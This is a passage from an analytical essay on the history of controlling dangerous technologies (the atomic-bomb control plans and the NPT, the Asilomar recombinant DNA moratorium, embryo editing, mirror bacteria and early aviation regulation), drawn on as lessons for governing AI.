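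A fairer list would cover every serious campaign to stop a technology in a given period, including the failures. The entries most relevant to AI would be technologies that promised large profits or military power, had no good substitute, and could be pursued by rival states acting alone. CFCs fail at least the second condition. Nuclear weapons and some kinds of genetic research come closer to meeting all three.

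## Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons were harder to control than CFCs because they gave states power that nothing else could match, and rival states could build them without anyone's permission. Heinberg counted the atomic bomb among societies' missed chances, but governments did try to control it in 1946, when only the United States had it. They tried again from 1963, with smaller aims, when four countries had it.

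### A warning before the first test

On 11 June 1945, five weeks before the first test explosion, seven scientists in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, finished a secret report for the government. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself. Secrecy would protect the country for only a few years, because Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts in 1940. Buying up the world's uranium would not work either, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and was bound to find some of its own. The report predicted that an arms race would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb, and that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August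 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

The scientists asked the government to demonstrate the bomb to other nations in a desert or on a barren island before deciding whether to use it against Japan. They feared that if America used it without warning, nobody would trust a later American offer to abolish it. They thought a signed promise would be worthless without working controls, and they outlined two ways to control the bomb. An international board could ration uranium ore, placing agents at the mines and allowing each nation too little to make explosives on a large scale. This would be simple, but it would rule out nuclear power. Or nations could produce as much as they liked while the board tracked every pound of uranium mined, which would need more trust.

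Collingridge's information problem was mild for nuclear weapons, because people who understood the technology foresaw both the danger and roughly when it would arrive. But many officials did not believe them. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which covers 1944 to 1951, describes an American war plan that assumed the country's nuclear monopoly would probably last until 1956.

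### The plan for international ownership

In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal to work out a policy, and consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote most of it. Their central argument, in the extract Atomic Archive published as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, was that inspection alone would fail. If nations ran their own uranium mines and production plants and promised to use them peacefully, inspectors would have to detect secret misuse inside lawful operations. The consultants proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the uranium and thorium, the mines, and every plant that could make bomb material. Any such mine or plant owned by anyone else would then be illegal, whatever the owner intended, so inspectors would only have to find it. The consultants thought the whole effort, from mine to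 bomb, was too large to hide.

Nations could still run small research reactors on material leased from the Authority. The consultants expected to "denature" this material to make it useless for bombs, but Zaidi and Dafoe point out that this is not technically possible. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no country would have a great advantage if the agreement collapsed.

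President Truman had appointed the financier Bernard Baruch to negotiate at the United Nations. Baruch revised the plan and presented it on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a different plan.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium and dangerous plants | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority runs dangerous plants, and private firms may mine | No international ownership |
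| Inspection | Mostly a by-product of ownership | Free access for the Authority, with an early survey of uranium | A committee under the Security Council |
| American bombs | Handed over in the last stage, with no date | Given up once controls and penalties work | Destroyed within three months |
| Violations | Warning signs give other nations time to react | Swift punishment, with no veto | Each country punishes its own offenders, and the veto stays |

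Each of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto its decisions. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), a speech reproduced by Atomic Archive, Baruch said that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might produce a bomb within 12 months, too little time for a long debate about punishment. According to Time's *Faces to the Sun*, delegates privately called his veto clause unrealistic. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought it hardly mattered, because the real penalty for a great power that broke the treaty would be war, and the other powers could go to war without a vote. But Baruch had told the American public that the clause was essential, which made it hard for him to give it up.

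### Why Moscow refused

The order of the steps favoured the United States. The Soviet Union would have to reveal its uranium deposits early, while the United States could keep making bombs until a late stage and abandon the process after learning what it wanted. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets had only two cards, their uranium and the state of their research, and that under the plan they would have to show both first. Soviet leaders also feared that inspectors would find targets for an American attack, and that the United States and its allies would dominate the Authority as they dominated the UN.

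Stalin had his own reason to refuse the Baruch Plan, because he wanted the bomb and had begun a crash programme to build it in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes telegrams between Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, which show that late in 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. The paper does not treat this as evidence that he wanted an agreement, since he also wished to deny the United States any political gain from its nuclear monopoly. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb.

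On 30 December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as Kihss (1946) reported in the New York Herald Tribune. The vote did not secure the plan's adoption, because the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council. According to a US Energy Department history published by OSTI, the plan was a dead letter by early 1947.

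Historians disagree about whether an agreement was ever possible. Chace (1996), in *Sharing the Atom Bomb*, wrote that the two powers might well have reached one if Washington had followed the approach of Acheson and Henry Stimson, the wartime Secretary of War. Zaidi and Dafoe think several causes would each have been enough to prevent it. One was that any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Stalin like a threat to his survival. They can imagine success only in a very different world, such as one where Stalin had died in 1945 or the two countries had been equally strong. A Times Higher Education review of Craig and Radchenko's *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* adds that news of Soviet atomic spying had made it politically suicidal for Truman to trust Moscow.

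The pessimists have the better case. Chace explains what Washington might have done differently, but the Soviet evidence gives little reason to think Stalin would have accepted even a fairer offer. The question is still open, because historians know far less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. Franck and his colleagues seem to have been wrong that only a lack of trust could prevent an agreement, since at least one government wanted the weapon more than an agreement.

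This result is awkward for the maturity argument. In 1947 the world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs, all in one country, and the technology was barely entrenched, but control still failed because of rivalry. Supporters of an early AI halt would face the same obstacle however young AI is. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of such comparisons, reports that rivals will not regard a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's technological lead. China could see a pause as unfair for this reason if it began while American companies were ahead.

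Some people in the late 1940s took the idea that control must come early as a reason to attack the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. Several American generals favoured an attack, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, according to someone who heard him speak, argued that America should strike first because afterwards it would be too late. The United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and did not know where many of the Soviet facilities were, and its public was tired of war. An attack would probably have started the kind of war that the advocates of control wanted to prevent.

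### The test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

By 1959 the United States and the Soviet Union had more than 10,000 warheads between them. Radioactive fallout from tests worried the public, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the two countries close to war. They had been discussing an end to all tests since 1958 but could not agree on inspections. Early in 1963 the Soviet Union offered two or three inspections a year, while the United States wanted at least seven.

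The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 avoided the quarrel over inspections by banning only the tests that other countries could detect from a distance, those in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Testing continued underground, where about three-quarters of the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests in history took place. France and China did not sign, and China went on testing in the atmosphere until 1980. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to stop the design of new weapons.

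The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was meant to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. It recognises five countries as nuclear powers, all of which had tested a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that the country has not diverted nuclear material to weapons. In return, these members may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the five nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Almost every country has joined. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

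The Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves uranium plants in national hands and relies on inspection, which Oppenheimer's group had expected to fail. They were partly right. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member in good standing, and inspectors grasped its extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. But most members have kept their promise. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which treats the treaty as a model for AI, describes a system whose rules states have agreed on, verified and enforced. This overstates the enforcement, since North Korea broke the rules, left the treaty and built a bomb.

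### Why bomb material is a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a scarce input through which a technology can be controlled. For nuclear weapons, that input is material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. The physics of a simple bomb has been public for decades, but the material is still hard to make. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs. Enrichment plants, which usually spin uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges, raise that share to 3 to 5 percent for most power reactors or about 90 percent for a weapon. A bomb can also use plutonium, which forms inside reactors, but a reprocessing plant has to dissolve the intensely radioactive used fuel to extract it. The IAEA assumes that a first bomb might take 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium.

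The weakness of enrichment as a chokepoint is that the same plants serve peaceful uses. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, while reactor fuel enriched to 4.5 percent contains about 21. Reaching that level takes about three-quarters of the work needed to reach 90 percent, so a country with a large civilian plant and a stock of reactor fuel is already most of the way to weapons-grade uranium.

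Inspectors at a uranium enrichment plant weigh and sample the gas going in and out, check how pipes connect the centrifuges, and wipe surfaces to collect dust. A single particle can show how far the plant has enriched uranium. In January 2023 the IAEA found particles enriched to 83.7 percent at Iran's Fordow plant, where Iran had declared enrichment to 60 percent. Iran attributed the finding to an unintended fluctuation.

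Reprocessing leaves traces too. In 1992 North Korea said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation, but the agency's samples showed that it had separated plutonium several times. A large commercial plant is harder to check, because even a small percentage error can amount to a lot of plutonium. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and its operators measure the flow to within 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs by the agency's measure.

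Hidden plants are the bigger problem. The American enrichment plants of 1945 were enormous, so Oppenheimer's group thought concealment impossible. Centrifuges use far less electricity and fit into ordinary-looking buildings. An exiled opposition group revealed Iran's plant at Natanz to the world in 2002. Better technology has made enrichment a weaker chokepoint, though it still holds back most countries. Some writers hope advanced chips can be a similar chokepoint for AI.

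Knowing about a stockpile does not determine how governments respond to it. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025, and afterwards the International Atomic Energy Agency could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent.

### Fewer nuclear states than Kennedy feared

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. By 1970 there were six, counting Israel, which has never confirmed its weapons. India tested a device in 1974, bringing the total to seven at most by 1975. Pakistan and North Korea have since built weapons, and the total is now nine. South Africa made six bombs and then dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory.

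Kennedy was warning of what might happen if diplomacy failed, so the gap between his forecast and the actual number of nuclear-armed countries does not reliably measure what diplomacy achieved. Such forecasts also tend to include countries that could build a bomb, many of which may never have wanted one.

The number of warheads peaked at about 70,000 in 1986. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated 12,241 in January 2025, a fall of more than four-fifths, though that total includes retired warheads waiting to be dismantled. The United States and Russia own nearly 90 percent of them. Part of the reduction took place under treaties that set limits and provided for inspections. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range weapons, restricted each to 1,550 deployed warheads and let each inspect the other up to 18 times a year. Inspections stopped in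 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. China has been expanding its arsenal, which the institute estimated at 600 warheads or more.

This record contradicts the strong version of the maturity argument if control means limiting a technology, but does not yet contradict it if control means removing the danger. States with vast arsenals, dedicated industries and military plans built around the bomb agreed to limit it, and most other states did not acquire it. However, the remaining warheads could still destroy the countries that own them and many others.

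The evidence for the weak version is mixed. Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union became easier after both had the bomb. Each could already retaliate against an attack, so extra warheads added little and neither had to trust the other with a monopoly. Satellites also let each side count the other's missile silos without sending inspectors. But the agreements they could reach by then were much less valuable. In 1946 the United States proposed that no nation should have the bomb, and by 1968 the nuclear powers were asking everyone else to accept that five of them did. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence can fairly use this point, because an agreement among states that already had such systems would not meet their aim.

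### Deterrence and luck

Sceptics doubt that treaties did much to limit the use, spread or number of nuclear weapons. They argue that no state has used one in war since 1945 because each feared retaliation, and because several close calls happened to end well. In 1983, for example, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer warning of American missiles was false. The sceptics can add that Germany and Japan went without nuclear weapons because America promised to defend them, that the American stockpile peaked in 1967, before any treaty limited it, and that the deepest cuts followed the end of the Cold War.

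Deterrence alone cannot explain why so few countries have nuclear weapons. If the weapons keep their owners safe, fear of attack should have led more countries to build them. American protection explains only some of this restraint. Argentina and Brazil were rivals with enrichment programmes, and neither had a close American nuclear guarantee. In 1991, after new civilian governments had chosen to end the rivalry, the two countries set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear plants. Both later joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspection gave each country a way to confirm that the other had ended the rivalry, which deterrence alone would not have provided.

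The sceptics' argument about luck is stronger. No treaty put Petrov on duty that night, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty did nothing to make the existing arsenals less prone to false alarms. It probably did limit the number of countries where someone might one day have to make the judgement Petrov made. Nobody can say how much safer that made the world, because there has been only one nuclear age to observe.

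## Recombinant DNA and heritable genome editing

The clearest case of a pause before a technology matured came in 1974, when molecular biologists succeeded in restraining recombinant DNA technology. They stopped some of their own experiments when colleagues asked them to, before anyone had sold a product made with the technique or shown that it had harmed anyone. The 1946 attempt to control the atomic bomb had failed, although that technology was just as young.

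To make recombinant DNA, scientists use enzymes to cut DNA from two sources and join the pieces into one molecule. They can then put the molecule into a bacterium, which copies it each time it divides and may also make a protein that the added DNA encodes.

### The Berg letter

The Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was the first to pause recombinant DNA work. In 1971 he was planning to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. In June another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned him to object that the hybrid might end up in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Berg consulted other scientists and that autumn put off the part of the experiment that involved *E. coli*.

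Other scientists soon found easier ways to join DNA. In June 1973 Herbert Boyer told a conference that he and Stanley Cohen had joined DNA carrying resistance to two different antibiotics. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy asked Berg to lead the study. He met six colleagues in April 1974, and more scientists, including Boyer and Cohen, signed the letter that followed.

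Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

- Type 1 would give bacteria genes for antibiotic resistance or for toxins that they did not already carry, or create new combinations of resistance.
- Type 2 would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

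The signers asked scientists only to think carefully before using other animal DNA. The deferral was to last until somebody had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. They also wanted the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee to study the risks and write guidelines, and they wanted an international meeting early the next year.

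Berg's group admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Unlike Heinberg, they did not claim to know enough about the danger, and they asked for time to find out. Their request was a practical answer to Collingridge's information problem. It was better designed than the 1925 suspension of leaded petrol because it also provided for a permanent body to keep studying the question.

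### What scientists agreed at Asilomar

About 150 scientists, some 60 of them from outside the United States, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. They argued a great deal. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted the moratorium to end without the strict rules that one working group had proposed. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on intestinal infections, asked which members of that group had handled bacteria that cause epidemics, and they admitted they had too little experience.

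Two things helped the scientists agree. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge in England, promoted biological containment, the use of bacteria and viruses weakened so that they could not survive outside the laboratory. On the last evening, a panel of lawyers explained who might sue the scientists if something went wrong, and which government agencies might take over if the scientists failed to agree. The next morning, a large majority voted that work should proceed with safeguards. Only four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, opposed the final statement.

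*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) matched the precautions to the estimated risk.

| Level of risk | Kind of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Scientists can assess the hazard accurately and expect it to be very small | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | The organism is new but probably no more harmful than before | No pipetting by mouth, restricted entry, safety cabinets for work that creates a fine spray |
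| Moderate | The organism might cause disease or disrupt nature | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, and weakened host organisms |
| High | The harm could be severe | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated waste, and hosts that tests show cannot grow outside |

Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature needed only the minimal level of containment. DNA from monkeys and other warm-blooded animals needed the moderate level, because it might contain hidden viruses that could infect people. Some experiments remained off limits, including those using DNA from highly dangerous germs or toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make something harmful. The participants expected to loosen or tighten these requirements as they learned more.

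### The NIH guidelines and their relaxation

The new NIH committee met the day after the conference and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director and author of the history cited above, issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976. They assigned each kind of experiment a physical containment level from P1 to P4 and a biological containment level from EK1 to EK3. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, an EK2 strain of *E. coli* had to be so weak that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. For EK3, scientists also had to confirm the strain's safety by feeding it to animals.

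Many people outside science thought the guidelines were too weak. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to stop work at the P3 level, and both agreed to do so while a board of eight citizens studied the question. The council then let the work resume under rules that, according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, were only slightly stricter than the NIH's. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* reports that members of Congress introduced twelve bills between 1976 and 1979 to regulate the research. They disagreed about how strict to be and passed none.

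By 1977 specialists had concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous germ. None of the experiments had done any harm, and revised guidelines eased the rules for the strain from January 1979. The NIH relaxed the rules much further in the early 1980s. The episode probably delayed research by no more than two or three years.

The revision was slow, since well over a year passed between the scientists' conclusion and the first real easing. The precautions also probably prevented little harm, because the most common experiments were never very dangerous. The risk from those experiments looks like a false alarm by the test Hansen and Tickner applied to other scares. The case is therefore good evidence that scientists can restrain themselves early and that unnecessary restraint need not do much harm, but it is not evidence that early restraint averted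 a disaster.

### Why scientists complied

The National Library of Medicine states that all scientists observed the moratorium. Nobody inspected laboratories, so this can only mean that there were no known violations, but the historical accounts mention open protests and no defiance.

Molecular biologists were not unusually willing to follow rules. In the early 1970s the NIH asked researchers who received certain hybrid viruses to sign an agreement to take precautions, and Fredrickson notes that a number of them broke it. Watson once listed for Andrew Lewis, a young NIH scientist, the ways he could force Lewis to hand over samples of such viruses.

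The moratorium of 1974 was easier to keep partly because the field was small. The signers of the letter included the technique's inventors, who were best placed to use it, so they were giving up their own experiments as well as asking others to stop. Anyone who ignored the request would have had trouble publishing the results without colleagues noticing. Governments also provided most of the money. The NIH could withhold grants from a laboratory that broke the later guidelines, and the French state applied the moratorium through its grant reviews in the summer of 1974.

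The request was also narrow, since it covered two types of experiment and left most of molecular biology unaffected. Scientists knew that a meeting early in 1975 would reconsider the pause, which lasted seven months, about as long as the minimum that the Future of Life Institute requested for AI in 2023. Because the pause was short and rivals were waiting too, a scientist who complied would lose little.

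All this makes it hard to say how much the technology's youth mattered. Young fields are often, but not always, small and publicly funded.

### Criticisms of Asilomar

Berg chose the final guest list himself, and nearly all the guests were leading molecular biologists. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent the conference an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely on their own and that the moratorium should continue until the public had a say. The participants did not formally discuss the letter. The historian Sheldon Krimsky later suggested that the organisers should have invited experts in infectious disease, environmental groups and people concerned with workplace safety, though he admitted that a wider meeting might have lost control of the agenda. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff raised a similar objection to the next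 stage, because the NIH, which funded most of the research, would also regulate it. The NIH partly addressed this complaint in 1978 by adding members from outside science to its committee.

The agenda was also narrow. Robert Sinsheimer, a molecular biologist who attended, complained that the conference had ignored the social and ethical consequences of genetic engineering, including its possible future use on humans, according to Inf'OGM (2025). The organisers also left out weapons. People thought the Biological Weapons Convention had largely settled the matter, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. That treaty took effect on 26 March 1975, a month after the conference (Imperiale and Casadevall, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, 2025).

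The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but then built a large secret weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Scientists in the programme made disease-causing bacteria resistant to antibiotics, the kind of work that Berg's group had asked everyone to defer. Five Soviet scientists had attended Asilomar, and their spokesman supported the agreement reached there, but civilian biologists could not bind a secret military programme. A voluntary pause in AI research would also be unable to bind such programmes.

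### The anniversary meeting of 2025

About 300 people from six continents came to Asilomar in February 2025 for a conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. Over about three months, they drafted 27 separate appeals, called entreaties, instead of a joint statement, and published each one that at least a tenth of the participants endorsed. One condemned biological weapons, a subject the first conference had avoided. Others dealt with releasing engineered organisms into the environment and using AI in biology.

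Biosafety Now's *spineless again*, a critical blog post, reports that participants agreed about the danger of mirror-image bacteria but reached no consensus on AI, synthetic cells, research on dangerous germs or engineered bacteria on farms. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reports that, outside the meeting, 49 organisations signed a statement saying scientists must not regulate themselves.

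The organisers invited a much wider group than Berg had in 1975, as his critics had wanted, and the meeting produced a much looser result. The group's size and variety only partly explain this. The 1975 participants also had just one technique to discuss, and their moratorium would have looked foolish if they had left without deciding what came next.

An example from the anniversary discussions shows why a norm among leading scientists now achieves less. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genetic sequences, left viruses that infect humans out of the training data so that the model would be less useful for making them. Within a month of the model's publication, a user added the missing data and put the new version online.

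### Editing human embryos

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an egg, a sperm or an early embryo, so that a child is born with the change and can pass it on. The gene-editing tool CRISPR made this much easier from 2012. According to *Trust in Science*, scientists then took much the same steps as they had in the 1970s, moving from informal talks to a published appeal and then to a conference.

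That conference, an international summit in Washington in December 2015, ended with a statement from its organisers. They said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate. They did not use the word "moratorium" or name anyone to decide when either condition had been met.

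In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited embryos to make children resistant to HIV, and that twin girls had been born. A third child was born later. Most scientists condemned the work, which carried unknown risks and had little medical purpose, since doctors have safer ways to prevent HIV infection. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

In March 2019 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Berg and two pioneers of CRISPR, called in *Nature* for a moratorium. Countries would forbid all births from edited embryos for a fixed period, perhaps five years, but still allow laboratory research. After that, each country could permit particular uses if it first gave public notice and consulted widely. No international agreement followed. In May 2025 three organisations that represent gene-therapy researchers and companies asked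 for a ten-year moratorium. Their members treat patients without changing what those patients' children inherit, and they would suffer if a scandal over edited babies turned the public against all gene editing.

By then some investors were backing embryo editing. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes a meeting in Berkeley of investors, scientists and companies interested in editing embryos, and names three start-ups with ambitions in the field. One of them, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026, and its co-founder Cathy Tie started another, Origin Genomics. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy* (2026) reports that Origin tests its tools on stem cells taken from donated embryos and hopes to prevent inherited diseases such as Huntington's. Bibaleze.si's *Otroci po naročilu*, a Slovenian report, says another company, Preventive,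 has raised $30 million from backers including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Preventive's founder says the company will publish its safety results before considering any trial in patients. It has also reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates, where the rules are looser.

These companies cannot legally use edited embryos to start a pregnancy in the United States, because since 2015 Congress has included a clause in the annual budget that stops the FDA from considering applications. Another budget clause forbids federal money for research that harms embryos, so private investors pay for the work, and the NIH has little of the influence through funding that made the 1976 guidelines effective. Restraint has still been substantial, since nobody has confirmed another birth from an edited embryo since He's experiment. But one scientist was enough to break the norm, and restraint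 now depends more on the law than on agreement among scientists.

### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have both reversed. Nobody has made one, and Glickstein (2026) estimates in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that it could become possible in 10 to 30 years.

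In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. They published a 299-page technical report with the article. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that several of the scientists had once regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. Viruses and other microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. If it escaped, it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

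The scientists were extrapolating from known biology, and they could be wrong. A mirror bacterium would find less food it could digest, and its reversed molecules might make it worse at infecting cells. But the scientists want to prevent the experiment that would settle the question. Learning from experience works when a mistake is survivable, and RAND's *Mirror Life* argues that the usual approach of watching a technology develop and then managing its harms does not apply here. Miotti makes a similar argument about superintelligence.

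The warning led to a series of meetings, including one at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 and another in Singapore in September 2026. In July 2026 the research organisation RAND published a strategy for preventing anyone from creating mirror life. Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* reprints its main points, which include working openly with China, because secrecy would make rivals suspicious and a bloc of allies could provoke the competition it was meant to avoid. KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report, adds that the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers issued their own warning in 2026. Proposed rules usually exempt useful mirror molecules, since some could become long-lasting medicines.

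So far, there is little enforcement behind this agreement. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that almost all experts oppose making a mirror organism but that preventing it is proving difficult. Part of the difficulty is deciding which steps to forbid, because research on mirror molecules for medicine also produces components that a mirror cell would need.

### Restraint and commercial returns

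When the Asilomar participants wrote their statement, recombinant DNA had no practical application, but some people already expected it to make money. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, while the moratorium was in force, and Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. Genentech's scientists used bacteria to make human insulin in 1978, and it went on sale in 1982. The biotechnology industry therefore grew while the NIH was relaxing its rules. The evidence of safety was good enough to justify relaxing them, but nobody can tell whether the NIH would have kept its rules despite pressure from the industry if the evidence had pointed to danger.

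Early rules did not drive the industry away. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) reports that Biogen chose Cambridge for its pilot plant because the city's rules were clear and consistent, and Cambridge later became a world centre of biotechnology. This is evidence against the claim that regulating a young technology must ruin it. But these rules covered how to do the work safely, and Biogen would have had no reason to build a plant in a city that banned the work.

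None of the three cases involves a pause that would cost companies a large existing income. The scientists who stopped in 1974 risked a few months' delay in publishing, and their university salaries did not depend on the experiments they gave up. Embryo editing might have a large market one day, but the companies working on it have no product to sell. Mirror bacteria have no market, and scientists can pursue most of the medical benefits without them. By contrast, the developers of the most capable AI models already earn billions of dollars a year from them and have borrowed and spent in the expectation of earning more.

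## Aircraft and the objection that rules can follow experience

The biologists who met at Asilomar wrote rules for experiments that had never hurt anyone, and they later found that many of the precautions were unnecessary. Critics of early AI regulation expect lawmakers to repeat this mistake on a larger scale. They argue that people who write rules early know too little, and that good rules come from seeing how a technology fails in use.

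### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson, who spent nine years in AI research after 1983, made this argument in May 2023 in Reason magazine's *Debate: Artificial Intelligence Should Be Regulated*. He wrote that rules against failures work best when the people writing them have a clear idea of how and in what circumstances failures typically happen, and that regulators usually proceed by trial and error. He thought it too early to regulate future AI systems because hardly anyone knew what might go wrong with them. He accepted that an AI system should follow the same rules as people doing the same work, such as giving medical advice. In *AI Risk Again*, from March 2023, he noted that someone living in 1500 could have done little to work out how to control twentieth-century weapons or organisations.

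Hanson uses Collingridge's information problem as a reason not to act. He also thinks acting early does a lot of harm, because rules inspired by vague fears tend to stop a technology instead of slowing it. He believes nuclear power, for example, has lost most of its potential to such rules over seventy years. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that with premature rules we might "lock ourselves in to some suboptimal dynamic". Laws can become entrenched just as technologies can, and the British electricity laws that left London with 65 utilities are an example.

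Hanson acknowledges an exception to his argument, which is the fear some people have that an AI system might improve itself so quickly that it goes from managing one building to conquering the world within about an hour. People could prevent that only by acting beforehand. He grants that it is logically possible but thinks it is too far from experience to plan for. He compares a slower loss of control to a military coup, which is bad for one country while the others carry on. His objection therefore assumes that the first failures will be small enough to survive. It also depends on how little people knew in 2023, so it weakens as they learn more. Anyone who accepts it should start writing rules once the typical failures are known.

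His opponent in the debate, the science writer Ronald Bailey, asked only for a ban on real-time facial recognition by governments. In *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, Bailey (2023) then endorsed Hanson's view of research. He quoted OpenAI's Sam Altman, who wanted to release weaker systems first so that developers would not have only "one shot to get it right". Releasing weaker systems first works if stronger ones fail in the same ways.

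### How aviation got its rules

Aviation is the best example of safety rules that followed experience. The Wright brothers made their first powered flight in 1903, but the United States had no federal law on air safety until the Air Commerce Act of May 1926. The Act required the Secretary of Commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft, write traffic rules and investigate accidents. Manufacturers and airlines had asked for the law because the industry's reputation for crashes kept passengers and investors away. Herbert Hoover, then commerce secretary, said that no other industry wanted the government to regulate it.

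American airlines carried only about 6,000 passengers in 1926, so Congress acted while commercial flying was very young. In this respect aviation supports the case for early control. But Congress put few technical rules in the act. It created an office to write and revise them, and the office based much of their content on what it learned from crashes.

Regulators now check an airliner in stages. The manufacturer and the regulator agree on the standards the design must meet, and the manufacturer then shows by calculation, ground tests and test flights that the design meets them. The regulator issues a type certificate for the design, a production certificate for the factory, and a certificate of airworthiness for each finished aircraft. If a fault appears later, the regulator can correct its earlier approval by issuing an airworthiness directive, which requires every owner of that type to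 inspect or repair their aircraft by a deadline.

The United States took decades to build a system for learning from air crashes. In March 1931 the wooden wing of a Fokker airliner broke in flight over Kansas, killing the football coach Knute Rockne and seven others. The Commerce Department had been keeping its accident findings secret, but under public pressure it released them in this case and grounded the type for inspection. The department also had to investigate crashes in which its own navigation aids might have failed, so in 1938 Congress gave investigations to a separate board. That board's successor, the National Transportation Safety Board, has been fully independent since 1975. Congress created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon and killed 128 people.

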